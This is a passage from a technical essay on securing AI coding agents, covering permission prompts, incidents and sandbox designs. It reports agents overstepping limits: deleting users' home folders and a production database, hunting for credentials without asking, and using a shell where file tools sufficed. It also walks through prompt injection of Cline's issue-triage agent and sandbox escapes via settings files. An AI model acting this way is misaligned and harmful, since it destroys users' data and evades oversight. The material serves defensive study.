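Grimmauld expects servers to manage without setuid well before desktops do, and Poettering seems to agree. In 2022 he thought it was too late to remove sudo from general-purpose distributions. *A security model for systemd* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports a 2025 talk in which Poettering called for an end to setuid "at least in well-defined systems".

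Removing setuid wouldn't close every route to root. After Copy Fail, a reader replying to *SUID needs to go* (bluca, 2026) noted that setuid programs were only the easiest target and that an attacker could have altered the password file instead. Removing setuid would still eliminate a decades-old source of root flaws, which is worth some inconvenience on a server.

Distributions may also restore setuid programs to support old software. SUSE had dropped the setuid helper from Apptainer, a container tool, because newer features seemed to make it unnecessary, but in 2026 a customer turned out to depend on it. The security team still found the code too complex but no longer found specific flaws, so it restored the helper for users who join a special group.

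## Coding agents with the developer's full rights, 2023 to 2026

Removing setuid programs would make it harder for a coding agent to become root, but it wouldn't protect the developer's own files. The agent already has the developer's rights, which are enough to read, change or delete those files. For the first few years, the main safeguard in many agents was to ask the developer before acting.

### Asking before each command

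Auto-GPT, one of the first agents to become popular, came out in March 2023. It ran as an ordinary program and asked its user to authorise each action, unless the user switched on a "continuous mode". Claude Code followed in 2025 and worked similarly. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it needed approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic exempted a few commands it considered safe, such as one that displays a file. That command can't damage the file, but the file may contain a password.

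The model proposes a command as text, and the program around the model shows it to the developer for approval. If the developer agrees, the program starts the command as an ordinary process under the developer's user ID. The kernel takes no part in the approval, so approval determines whether the command starts but doesn't limit what it can reach.

Developers also could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, because the agent would soon stop to ask for approval. Some therefore turned the checks off with an option that has "dangerously" in its name. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable "full access" mode.

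### Why approving a command's text allows so much

An allowlist is a compromise between reviewing every command and reviewing none. A developer who is tired of approving the same command can add a rule that lets the agent run it without asking. The rule typically matches the start of the command's text.

A command's text names a program, but what the program does also depends on code and settings outside that text. A rule that allows a project's tests also allows whatever code the test files contain, and the agent may have just edited those files. A rule that allows Python allows any Python program, including one that deletes files or starts other programs. A package manager, which downloads and installs other people's code, may run a script that came with the package. If a deletion command refers to a folder through an environment variable, the text doesn't show which folder will be deleted.

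Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an attempt to deal with this. A second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the developer. Anthropic instructs it to judge an action by its effect rather than its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers what the script does. Auto mode also suspends any user rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic had to list those rules, and concedes that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete", as telnetd's developers found with environment variables.

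These broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule for shell commands; 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python's, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. Some may have run inside a sandbox, where skipping approval is much less risky, but Anthropic doesn't report those separately.

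### User Account Control

Microsoft had already tried asking people for permission on a very large scale. Windows Vista, which reached home users in 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC). About 75% of Windows machines had a single account with full administrative rights, according to Fathi's *User Account Control*. Under UAC, a person who logged in to such an account received two security tokens, one with ordinary rights and one with an administrator's. Programs ran with the ordinary token. When a program needed the administrator's token, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve.

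Fathi, who led development of the core of Windows, published what Microsoft had learned from volunteers' machines. Home users with administrative rights approved 89% of the prompts in Vista and 91% after its first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were responding "out of habit" because there were so many prompts, and added that many would call this entirely predictable.

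Russinovich writes in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that the User Account Control prompt was mainly a convenience, though many people took it for a barrier against malicious software. Without it, people would have had to switch to an administrator's account, and they would have stayed there. Microsoft had at first wanted a true security boundary but gave up that goal because it would have made Windows harder to use and broken existing programs. For example, the prompt named the program requesting more rights but not the libraries it would load. Ordinary programs could also influence programs with administrative rights through settings they shared.

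Microsoft still doesn't count UAC as a security boundary and offers no reward for reporting ways around it. It later announced Administrator protection, which gives approved programs their extra rights through a separate hidden account. Microsoft described this feature as a new security boundary, but its published list of boundaries, as revised in May 2026, didn't include it.

UAC led developers to stop demanding rights their programs didn't need, and the number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008. The prompts probably did more good by annoying developers into making this change than by informing users.

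UAC also covered fewer actions than an agent's permission prompts do. It prompted only for system-wide changes, not for what a program did to its user's own files. Russinovich pointed out that malicious software could steal or delete all of those files with ordinary rights. An agent's prompts do cover the user's files, which is why they appear so often.

### How carefully people review an agent's requests

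People approve an agent's requests at least as readily as they approved UAC's:

| Request | Share approved |
|---|---|
| System changes in Windows Vista | 89% |
| System changes after Vista's first major update | 91% |
| Claude Code's actions, early 2026 | 93% |
| Claude Code's actions, August 2026 | 97% |
| Claude Code's plans, August 2026 | 61% |

Most of an agent's requests are harmless, so even a perfectly careful developer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Developers can also reject a plan for many reasons besides safety, so the lower approval rate for plans isn't proof that they pay closer attention to safety there.

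Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because the experimenters knew which request should be refused. While each tester worked with the agent in a test environment, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more requests.

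The testers had no files of their own at stake, so developers on their own laptops may be more careful. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive. Even if developers did twice as well, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each.

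Anthropic was testing its own product, and its earlier results were worse. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Since August 2026, it has nonetheless been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless users had already chosen another mode.

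The choice of model may matter more against prompt injection than who approves the model's actions. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with approval switched off. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks tailored to a current one might succeed more often.

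### Which requests should still go to a person

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* recommends human approval for high-risk operations and automatic policies for everything else. Anthropic similarly advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. The usual reason for limiting human review to such cases is that attention runs out, and the testers' decline over a session supports this.

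But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so showing fewer prompts wouldn't be enough. The wording matters too. When Microsoft tested simpler prompts for Windows 7, the share of participants who could explain why they were seeing one rose from 13% to 83%. The test measured understanding rather than good decisions, but a developer would probably hesitate longer over "delete everything in your home folder" than over a line of shell code.

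A better reason to involve the user is that only the user knows what they meant. When auto mode missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own machine, and analysing the command can't show this. Asking is worthwhile when the answer is unclear and the action can't be undone. An edit inside the project isn't worth interrupting the user for, because they can reverse it with version control.

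### Deleted files, borrowed credentials and the Cline release

In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's later diagnosis, based on the user's log, that the agent had accidentally included the user's home folder in a command to delete a few other folders.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The investor Matt Shumer wrote that it had "just accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that the deletion happened during a clean-up task in a mode with little supervision, and that Shumer stopped the process too late. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, investigated a handful of such reports. In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), he said the deletions happened most often in full access mode, without a sandbox or automatic review. The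 model tried to point the home folder's environment variable to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

According to Slashdot, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported days after Shumer's post that the same model had deleted his entire production database. The AI Incident Database describes the work as local testing. Sottiaux's explanation covers home folders but not how a local test could reach a production database.

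Anthropic's internal incident log includes a less dramatic example. An agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials without asking. Those credentials might have worked, but their owner could have issued them for a different job.

The compromise of Cline, another coding agent, began on a server. In December 2025 its developers set up a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports submitted on GitHub, where Cline keeps its code. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report and that the agent reading it could run shell commands. An attacker could therefore take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a report. The agent's job had few permissions, but it shared stored files with the job that published new versions, so an attacker who controlled the first job could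 get the second job's credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line version of Cline, and left the exposed one working.

On 17 February somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline with one addition, an installation script that installed an unrelated program called OpenClaw. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the token's theft to the flaw in the sorting agent. The false version was available for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline withdrew the version, revoked the token and changed its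 publishing system so that the release job proves its identity instead of using a stored token.

OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low. That rating is fair for what the script did, but the script could have done anything that the developers who installed the package could do.

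In each case the software used a right that the task didn't need, or needed only in a narrower form:

| Incident | Right used | What the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted home folders | Deleting any file the user owned | Deleting files in certain project or temporary folders |
| Deleted database | Changing live data | A test database |
| Search for credentials | Reading every token within reach | At most the token for that service |
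| Cline's sorting agent | Running shell commands | Reading reports and responding to them |
| Cline's false release | Running a script under the developer's account | Installing Cline alone |

More permission prompts would not have prevented all of these. The developers in OpenAI's typical case had switched approval off. Cline's sorting agent ran automatically, with nobody there to answer a prompt. Somebody who agreed to install Cline would have had no reason to refuse the false version, because the request would have looked the same.

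Agents also sometimes choose broader rights than they need. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes a small experiment in which an agent had a shell as well as tools for reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, it used the shell for a task that required only the file tools. Removing the shell is a simple remedy, but a coding agent usually needs one for other tasks.

### Why most developers surveyed did without a sandbox

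A sandbox would have kept the deletions away from the rest of the home folder. Yet only 38.2% of the agent users in Prasakis's survey were using one, and 51.5% had never tried. The 35 who had never used a sandbox could choose several reasons:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of a good option | 11 |
| Benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandbox was enough | 7 |
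| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Most of these people hadn't considered and rejected sandboxes. Those who had tried one complained mainly about inconvenience. Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty, but six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

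The exact percentages don't mean much. Prasakis thinks real use is probably well below 38.2%, because his informal sample leaned towards people who know about security. He also wrote the questions while planning his own sandbox, and acknowledges that a fixed list of answers can steer people towards them.

The survey may also undercount current users. Seven people said they had never used an isolation environment but also said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If they had that sandbox switched on, they were using an isolation environment without counting it, and the true share of current users in the sample would be nearly half.

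When Prasakis asked current and former users what an ideal sandbox would offer, many wanted one that was "nearly invisible" and took little effort to run. Others wanted to save and reuse a working setup, or wanted finer control over what the agent could reach.

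## Sandboxes built for coding agents, 2025 to 2026

The developers Prasakis surveyed wanted a sandbox they would hardly notice, and the companies that make agents have tried to supply one. By October 2026, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes, according to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026). Others offer separate sandboxes that work with several agents. Nearly all of these are built from older parts, such as user accounts, namespaces, system call filters and virtual machines. They differ mainly in which files an agent may read, which it may change and which other computers it may contact.

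### Claude Code's file and network limits

Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. It covers the shell commands the agent runs and every program those commands start.

On Linux the sandbox uses bubblewrap, a small tool that starts a program in new namespaces. Bubblewrap assembles a file system for the program, in which each folder is writable, read-only or missing. On a Mac the sandbox uses Seatbelt, the part of Apple's kernel that also confines iPhone apps. Seatbelt leaves the file system as it is and gives the process a profile, a set of rules that the kernel checks whenever the process tries to do something. Neither tool needs root, but bubblewrap needs user namespaces. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict those, so an administrator has to make an exception for bubblewrap.

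Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes defaults that let commands read almost the whole computer but write only inside the project folder and contact only approved domains. A developer can tighten these defaults, for example by hiding the home folder except for the project.

Sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy forwards connections to approved domains and prompts the developer about new ones.

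The filesystem and network limits depend on each other. If an agent could read an SSH key and contact any server, it could send the key away. If it could write anywhere but had no network access, it could add a line to a shell start-up file. That line would run outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time the developer opened a terminal.

When Anthropic announced the sandbox, it claimed that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal SSH keys. Under the default settings, though, a command can read the keys, and only the limit on network access stops it from sending them elsewhere. That protection depends on which domains are approved. The proxy checks the site's name but not the encrypted contents of the connection, so if the list includes a site where anybody can store files, such as GitHub, a command can send the keys there through what Lampson would have called a storage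 channel.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts may help security indirectly, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests.

The sandbox also leaves a good deal uncovered:

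- The developer has to turn it on.
- If it can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, much as OpenSSH's server did until 2026.
- When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it again outside, which puts the decision back with a person reading a prompt. Developers can disable this.
- The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead of the sandbox.
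- Docker doesn't work inside it, and Anthropic suggests running Docker's commands outside.

### Codex on Windows: from a restricted token to separate accounts

OpenAI's Codex has similar defaults. It can read almost any file and write in the project folder, but it needs permission to use the network. It also relies on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Windows has no direct equivalent, so Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give Codex full access.

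OpenAI engineer Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes how the company filled this gap. It began by considering three features that Windows already had:

| Windows feature | What it does | Why OpenAI rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| AppContainer | Confines an app to resources listed in advance | An agent runs shells, compilers and whatever else it turns out to need |
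| Windows Sandbox | Opens a disposable virtual machine | It is separate from the developer's files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't have it |
| Integrity levels | Stops less trusted processes from changing more trusted files | Opening the project folder to the agent would open it to every other low-trust program |

OpenAI then built a prototype that ran commands under the developer's own account, but with a restricted token. A token records a process's identity and rights, which Windows checks when the process requests access. With a restricted token of this kind, Windows allows a write only if both the developer's account and at least one identity on a second list attached to the token have permission to change the file.

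For the second list, OpenAI created an identity that belonged to no real user. It gave this identity write access to the project folder but blocked it from a few places inside, including the version-control data and the agent's own settings. The list also had to include the group Everyone, so the agent can still write to any folder that anyone can write to. Codex warns developers when it finds such folders.

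The prototype couldn't enforce its network limits. Adding rules to Windows Firewall normally requires an administrator, and OpenAI wanted developers to be able to set up the sandbox without one. An administrator couldn't have solved the problem anyway, because the firewall can match a rule to a user or a program file but not to an identity on a token's second list. A rule for the user would also have cut off the developer, and a rule for Python would have cut off every Python program on the machine.

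So OpenAI fell back on inherited settings. It set environment variables directing web traffic to an address where nothing was listening, and put dummy copies of the SSH tools first in the search path. Ordinary tools then failed to connect, as intended. But a program can ignore its environment and open a connection itself, and Wiesen accepts that the limits were only "advisory". Setuid programs were vulnerable because they trusted variables set by their callers. OpenAI's limits depended on programs doing the same, which hostile code has no reason to do.

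The second version needs an administrator's approval once, during setup, and creates two local Windows accounts. One is for commands that should stay offline, and a firewall rule blocks all its outgoing traffic. The other is for commands that may use the network. To run a command, Codex starts a helper program under one of these accounts, and the helper creates the restricted token and starts the command with it. Codex itself still runs as the developer, without administrator rights.

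This restores the separation that time-sharing systems provided between people. On the laptop with an unconfined agent, the kernel could not distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's own programs. Now they run as different users, so the file system and firewall can treat them differently. The boundary between users is also one of the ten that Microsoft intends to defend with security updates, so Codex no longer depends only on limits that OpenAI devised.

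OpenAI deliberately gave up part of this separation. A Windows account normally can't read another account's home folder, but development tools keep their settings there and would fail without them. Setup therefore lets the sandbox accounts read the developer's home folder, along with the folders for Windows and installed programs. The agent can't alter those files, but it may be able to read any unencrypted token among them.

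Data that Windows encrypts for the developer's account is probably safer than before, because the agent's commands now run as a different user.

Company policy sometimes forbids new accounts or firewall rules on laptops. Codex then falls back on the earlier design, which OpenAI's *Windows* calls weaker but still useful. A company's security policy may therefore leave its developers with the weaker sandbox.

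Microsoft also tried separate accounts, in a Windows 11 preview that began in late 2025. An agent ran under its own standard account in a separate desktop session and could reach only a few of the user's personal folders, such as Documents and Downloads. Microsoft designed this for agents that operate ordinary desktop apps. Such limited access suits a program that edits documents better than one that needs a compiler and its settings, which is probably why OpenAI let its agent read much more.

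### Landlock and Sandlock

Linux can also confine a program without creating accounts or namespaces. Landlock, part of the kernel since 2021, lets any process restrict itself to the files and folders it lists. Every program it starts inherits the restriction, and none can loosen it. A small launcher can therefore restrict itself and then start a compiler that has no Landlock support of its own. Later kernels added limits on network ports and on some kinds of communication with processes outside the sandbox.

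Landlock can allow connections to a port but can't tell one website from another. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, combine it with seccomp to get finer control. Their sandbox gives the kernel every rule that is known beforehand, such as which folders a command may read. Other decisions depend on what the command does while it runs, and for these seccomp can pause a system call and notify a supervisor, which is an ordinary process outside the sandbox. A network connection then works as follows:

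1. The command asks the kernel to connect to an address.
2. The kernel holds the request and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the address and compares the copy with a list it prepared when the sandbox started.
4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection from its own copy, using the command's network socket. Otherwise it refuses.

The copy prevents a race in which another thread of the command changes the address after the supervisor approves the request but before the kernel acts on it. Multics's developers fixed the same problem in the 1970s, also by copying the arguments first.

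Sandlock's default file rules are stricter than Claude Code's. A command can read only what its policy lists, so the rest of the home folder is closed to it. Sandlock can also store a command's file changes in a separate layer, which the developer inspects and then keeps or discards. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in that layer, the original remains intact unless the developer keeps the change.

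Wang and Zheng measured the cost on a Linux workstation:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Writes to a Redis database, per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| A short network exchange, with Sandlock checking each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

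An agent may run dozens of short commands in a minute, so startup time matters more here than for a server that runs for weeks. The slower network exchange hardly matters, because a single request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

There is less evidence that Sandlock confines programs. It passed all ten of its developers' checks, but these covered only ordinary attempts to break a rule, not attempts to defeat the supervisor. Sandlock also trusts the host's kernel completely, and Wang and Zheng still recommend microVMs for separating hostile customers. Sandlock does handle missing features well. It won't run on Linux versions older than 6.12, whereas Claude Code by default carries on when its sandbox is unavailable.

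### Giving the agent its own machine

Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) argues that sandboxes of this kind confine only the agent's process and not the environment it works in, so the agent constantly needs the host for basic jobs such as installing packages, and the developer keeps getting prompts.

The limits in Claude Code and Codex apply to a command and to every program it starts. These limits can make it hard to install software, because system software goes in folders that the agent can't write to. A project that uses Docker has to run outside Claude Code's sandbox.

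Docker's first sandbox release, in November 2025, ran each agent in a container inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine. Docker has since moved to microVMs. Sekaran and Selajev write in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that each sandbox now has its own kernel and a private copy of the Docker Engine. An agent can install packages and start containers in its sandbox without access to the host's Docker Engine.

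SideKernel, which Prasakis built for Macs, has a similar design. It uses Apple's virtualization software to start a small Linux machine that can access only the current project folder on the Mac's disk. The agent can ask for other files, and the developer approves the request in a window outside the sandbox. The developer can also block all network access except the connection to Anthropic's model.

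When a program in the sandbox opens a network port, as a web server under test would, SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the Mac for the developer's convenience. Prasakis acknowledges that a hostile agent could use this to offer the developer a malicious service.

Prasakis compared five sandboxes on 23 features drawn from his survey, such as whether a 10 GB file can be transferred into the sandbox intact. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of them, and the other three had 12. He acknowledges that he built one of the two top-scoring sandboxes and chose the tests. The score measures convenience, and SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review.

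Anthropic runs Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a full virtual machine. Claude Code's users can usually read a shell command, but Anthropic didn't expect everyone who works with documents to be able to, so Cowork needed a boundary that didn't depend on the user's judgement. Users choose which folder to share and can make it read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The last option wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting a file with rubbish, but it should prevent the most common kind of accident, which is deleting files.

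At first, all of Cowork's agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't explain what had gone wrong. Anthropic then moved the loop that calls the model out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits what that code can reach.

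*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents a similar approach for the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Every command the agent issues runs in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and sites the developer allows. The three interchangeable prototypes are built on WebAssembly, Apple's containers and QEMU.

The main designs compare like this:

| Design | May read | May write | May contact |
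|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Almost everything, unless the developer hides it | The project folder | Approved domains |
| Codex on Windows | Most of what the developer can read | Most of the project folder | Nothing without permission |
| Sandlock | Listed folders | Listed folders, or a layer the developer can discard | Listed addresses |
| Docker Sandboxes | Its own machine and the project folder | The same | Sites the developer's rules allow |
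| SideKernel | Its own machine, the project folder and approved files | Its own machine and the project folder | Anything, or only Anthropic's model |
| Claude Cowork | Its own machine and the shared folder | The same, unless the user restricts it | Approved domains |

The virtual machines are much better at keeping an agent from reading files it shouldn't, because files that nobody has shared aren't in the virtual machine. With Seatbelt and bubblewrap, the agent runs on the same computer as all the files, so somebody has to decide which to hide. But a separate kernel doesn't protect a folder that the developer has shared with write access, so an agent in a microVM can ruin a project in that folder as thoroughly as an agent without a sandbox.

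A Linux machine on a Mac also can't do everything the Mac can. For example, SideKernel can't be used to test a native Mac app, so some developers will need Seatbelt despite its weaknesses.

### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

An agent needs credentials to work, including at least the key for its own model. If a key is inside the sandbox, any program there can read it. A credential proxy avoids this by keeping the key on the host. The agent sends its request without a usable key, and the proxy adds the real one before forwarding the request.

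SideKernel does this for Claude's credentials, which it stores in the Mac's keychain. The exception is a first login from inside the sandbox, after which SideKernel copies the new credentials to the keychain and immediately deletes them from the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes also has a store for other secrets, such as database passwords, which SideKernel doesn't have yet.

The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers has a more selective proxy for Git, the version-control system. Inside the sandbox, Git has a credential that works only with the proxy. When the agent tries to publish its changes, the proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the changes are going to the agreed branch. It attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks pass.

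OpenSSH's monitor similarly signs data without handing over the private key. In both designs, an attacker who takes over the confined part can make requests while they control it, but can't copy the key to use elsewhere or later.

A proxy that attaches a token to every request it receives would be a textbook confused deputy. The agent couldn't steal the token, but it could use all of the token's rights by sending requests through the proxy. Checking each request therefore matters as much as hiding the token, and is harder, because the proxy's developer has to know which requests the task needs.

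Approved domains raise the same difficulty. Anthropic first saw its list as a filter on destinations, but after an incident with Cowork it came to see each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent access to everything the site can do. Sandlock can be more precise by letting an agent read from a site but not upload to it. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, Sandlock must first decrypt it, which works only if the programs inside the sandbox accept the sandbox's own security certificate.

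### CaMeL: object capabilities for prompt injection

All these sandboxes treat the agent as one program with one set of rights. If the agent is allowed to read private files, read text from strangers and send messages, a prompt injection can make it combine the three. Wang and Zheng point out that a single sandbox can't prevent this, because a legitimate task often needs all three.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the agent instead. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy.

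Suppose a developer asks for a private test report to be sent to the address in a project's notes, and an attacker has edited those notes. Hidden instructions to also send the developer's keys would fail, because the model that reads the notes can't add a step to the program. The attacker could still change the address, but the interpreter tracks that the address came from the notes, and a policy can require the interpreter to ask the developer before sending a private report there.

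The second model is confined much as a program on KeyKOS was. It has no reference to any tool, so no text can make it call one. CaMeL's "capabilities" differ slightly from Hardy's because they are labels that travel with data and limit how it can be used. They address the weakness that Rajani and colleagues identified, in which an attacker supplies no capability but influences how the deputy uses its own.

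The protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set covering e-mail, banking, travel and office messaging, compared with 84% for an agent without it. That loss seems reasonable for an assistant that handles somebody's bank account.

CaMeL's design would probably be harder to apply to coding, because its first model has to plan without reading the untrusted material, whereas a programmer fixing a bug decides what to do next by reading the code. Policies for shell commands are also hard to write, because a shell command can do nearly anything.

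Sandlock makes the same division at the operating-system level. A developer can split a task into stages joined by pipes, each with its own limits, so that the stage reading untrusted text has no network access and the stage with network access can't read the private files. The kernel enforces these limits but doesn't check what passes between stages, so a compromised stage can still pass on misleading data. The protection also depends on the developer dividing the task sensibly.

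### Are policy-based sandboxes weaker than microVMs?

Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but thinks it is less obvious whether Seatbelt is too. A program sandboxed with Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, as a container does, but the kernel also checks the program's actions against a policy. He suggests that the answer depends on whom the sandbox is meant to stop, and leaves the question to future research.

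One recent comparison includes products of both kinds. Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, written for Kudelski Security, covers four:

| Product | How it confines the agent |
|---|---|
| nono | Seatbelt on a Mac, Landlock on Linux |
| OpenShell | Landlock for files, seccomp for system calls |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM |

The description of OpenShell comes from NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent*, which names NVIDIA's own tool as the best.

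TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four sandboxes against six kinds of attack: Claude Code's sandbox, nono and two of TNG's own, one of them based on containers. None blocked all six, though TNG judged each better than no sandbox. None was a microVM, so the test can't settle Prasakis's question.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov made more careful measurements, but only of microVMs, gVisor and containers. They found that some products immediately adopted a patched version of the software they are built on, while another was at least 471 days behind. They also warn against trusting software just because it has no published flaws if nobody has tested it thoroughly. A microVM from a small project could easily be both out of date and unexamined, whereas Apple maintains Seatbelt and has had to defend it on every iPhone.

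Copy Fail showed that a well-maintained microVM is still the better choice against an agent that can find and exploit kernel flaws, and such agents now exist.

Against mistakes and most prompt injections, which folders and sites the agent can reach probably matters more than which mechanism confines it. A strict Seatbelt profile that hides the home folder protects an SSH key better than a microVM that shares the home folder. Developers need to know these settings to compare them, but Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly enough for anyone to judge how far to trust them.

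## Which old failures recur with agents, 2025 to 2026

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but other programs on the laptop read the files it writes, pass it their settings and carry out its requests. Many of the agent failures reported since 2025 happened in this surrounding software, and they resemble older ones:

| Old failure | Earlier example | Counterpart with agents | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
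| Confused deputy | Hardy's compiler overwrote billing records for a user with no right to them | An editor runs a command that the agent put in the project's settings | Stop the agent from writing to settings files |
| Inherited state | Telnetd passed a stranger's variables to the login program | Every command gets the developer's tokens and search path | Start from an empty environment |
| Excess power | Setuid programs ran as root to do small jobs | A container service with root's rights takes requests from the agent | Keep the service out of reach, or give the agent its own |
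| Shared identity | Any program could change all of its user's files | Several agents run under one account | Give each agent an account |

### Programs that act on the agent's files

Besides source code, a project folder may contain editor settings, standing instructions for the agent, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as when the developer opens the project. The sandbox lets the agent write to this folder because the agent works there. The editor runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights, and treats the settings as if the developer had written them.

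If the agent has changed those settings, the editor becomes a confused deputy. The agent isn't allowed to run commands outside the sandbox, but the editor is, and the editor can't distinguish the agent's instructions from the user's. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security found, over several months, failures of this general kind in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, where trusted programs on the host acted on files the agent was allowed to write.

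The usual fix is to make settings files read-only for the agent, even inside the project. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists this as one of three mandatory controls, along with limits on network access and on writing outside the project. NVIDIA's security testers also don't want developers to approve exceptions from a prompt, so anyone who wants different settings has to edit the file by hand. This rule is strict but sensible, because people approve nearly everything an agent asks for and a bad setting lasts. If the setting reaches a shared repository, it can affect every colleague who copies the project. Codex on Windows already blocks its agent from changing its own settings and the version-control data.

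Write protection, though, depends on a list of every file that programs on the host treat as instructions, and a new editor extension can add another. Telnetd's developers had the same problem with environment variables. NVIDIA therefore also recommends running the editor and everything it starts in the sandbox. A command that the agent put in the settings would then run with only the agent's rights, much as Hardy wanted the compiler to write debugging output with only the user's rights.

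Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands but leaves hooks, file tools and MCP servers on the host. (MCP servers are programs that provide outside tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting the two.) Running the entire Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine confines these as well.

Neither repair covers the project's own code, which the agent writes and the developer eventually runs. If the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, the agent's code runs with the developer's rights, with no settings file involved. The developer can run the tests in the sandbox or read the changes first, but can't write-protect files the agent needs to edit.

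An agent can also be the confused deputy. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes an agent that helps a company's developers by using the company's credentials. An employee with no access to a repository can ask the agent to fetch something from it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that NVIDIA's testers found several agents that held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.

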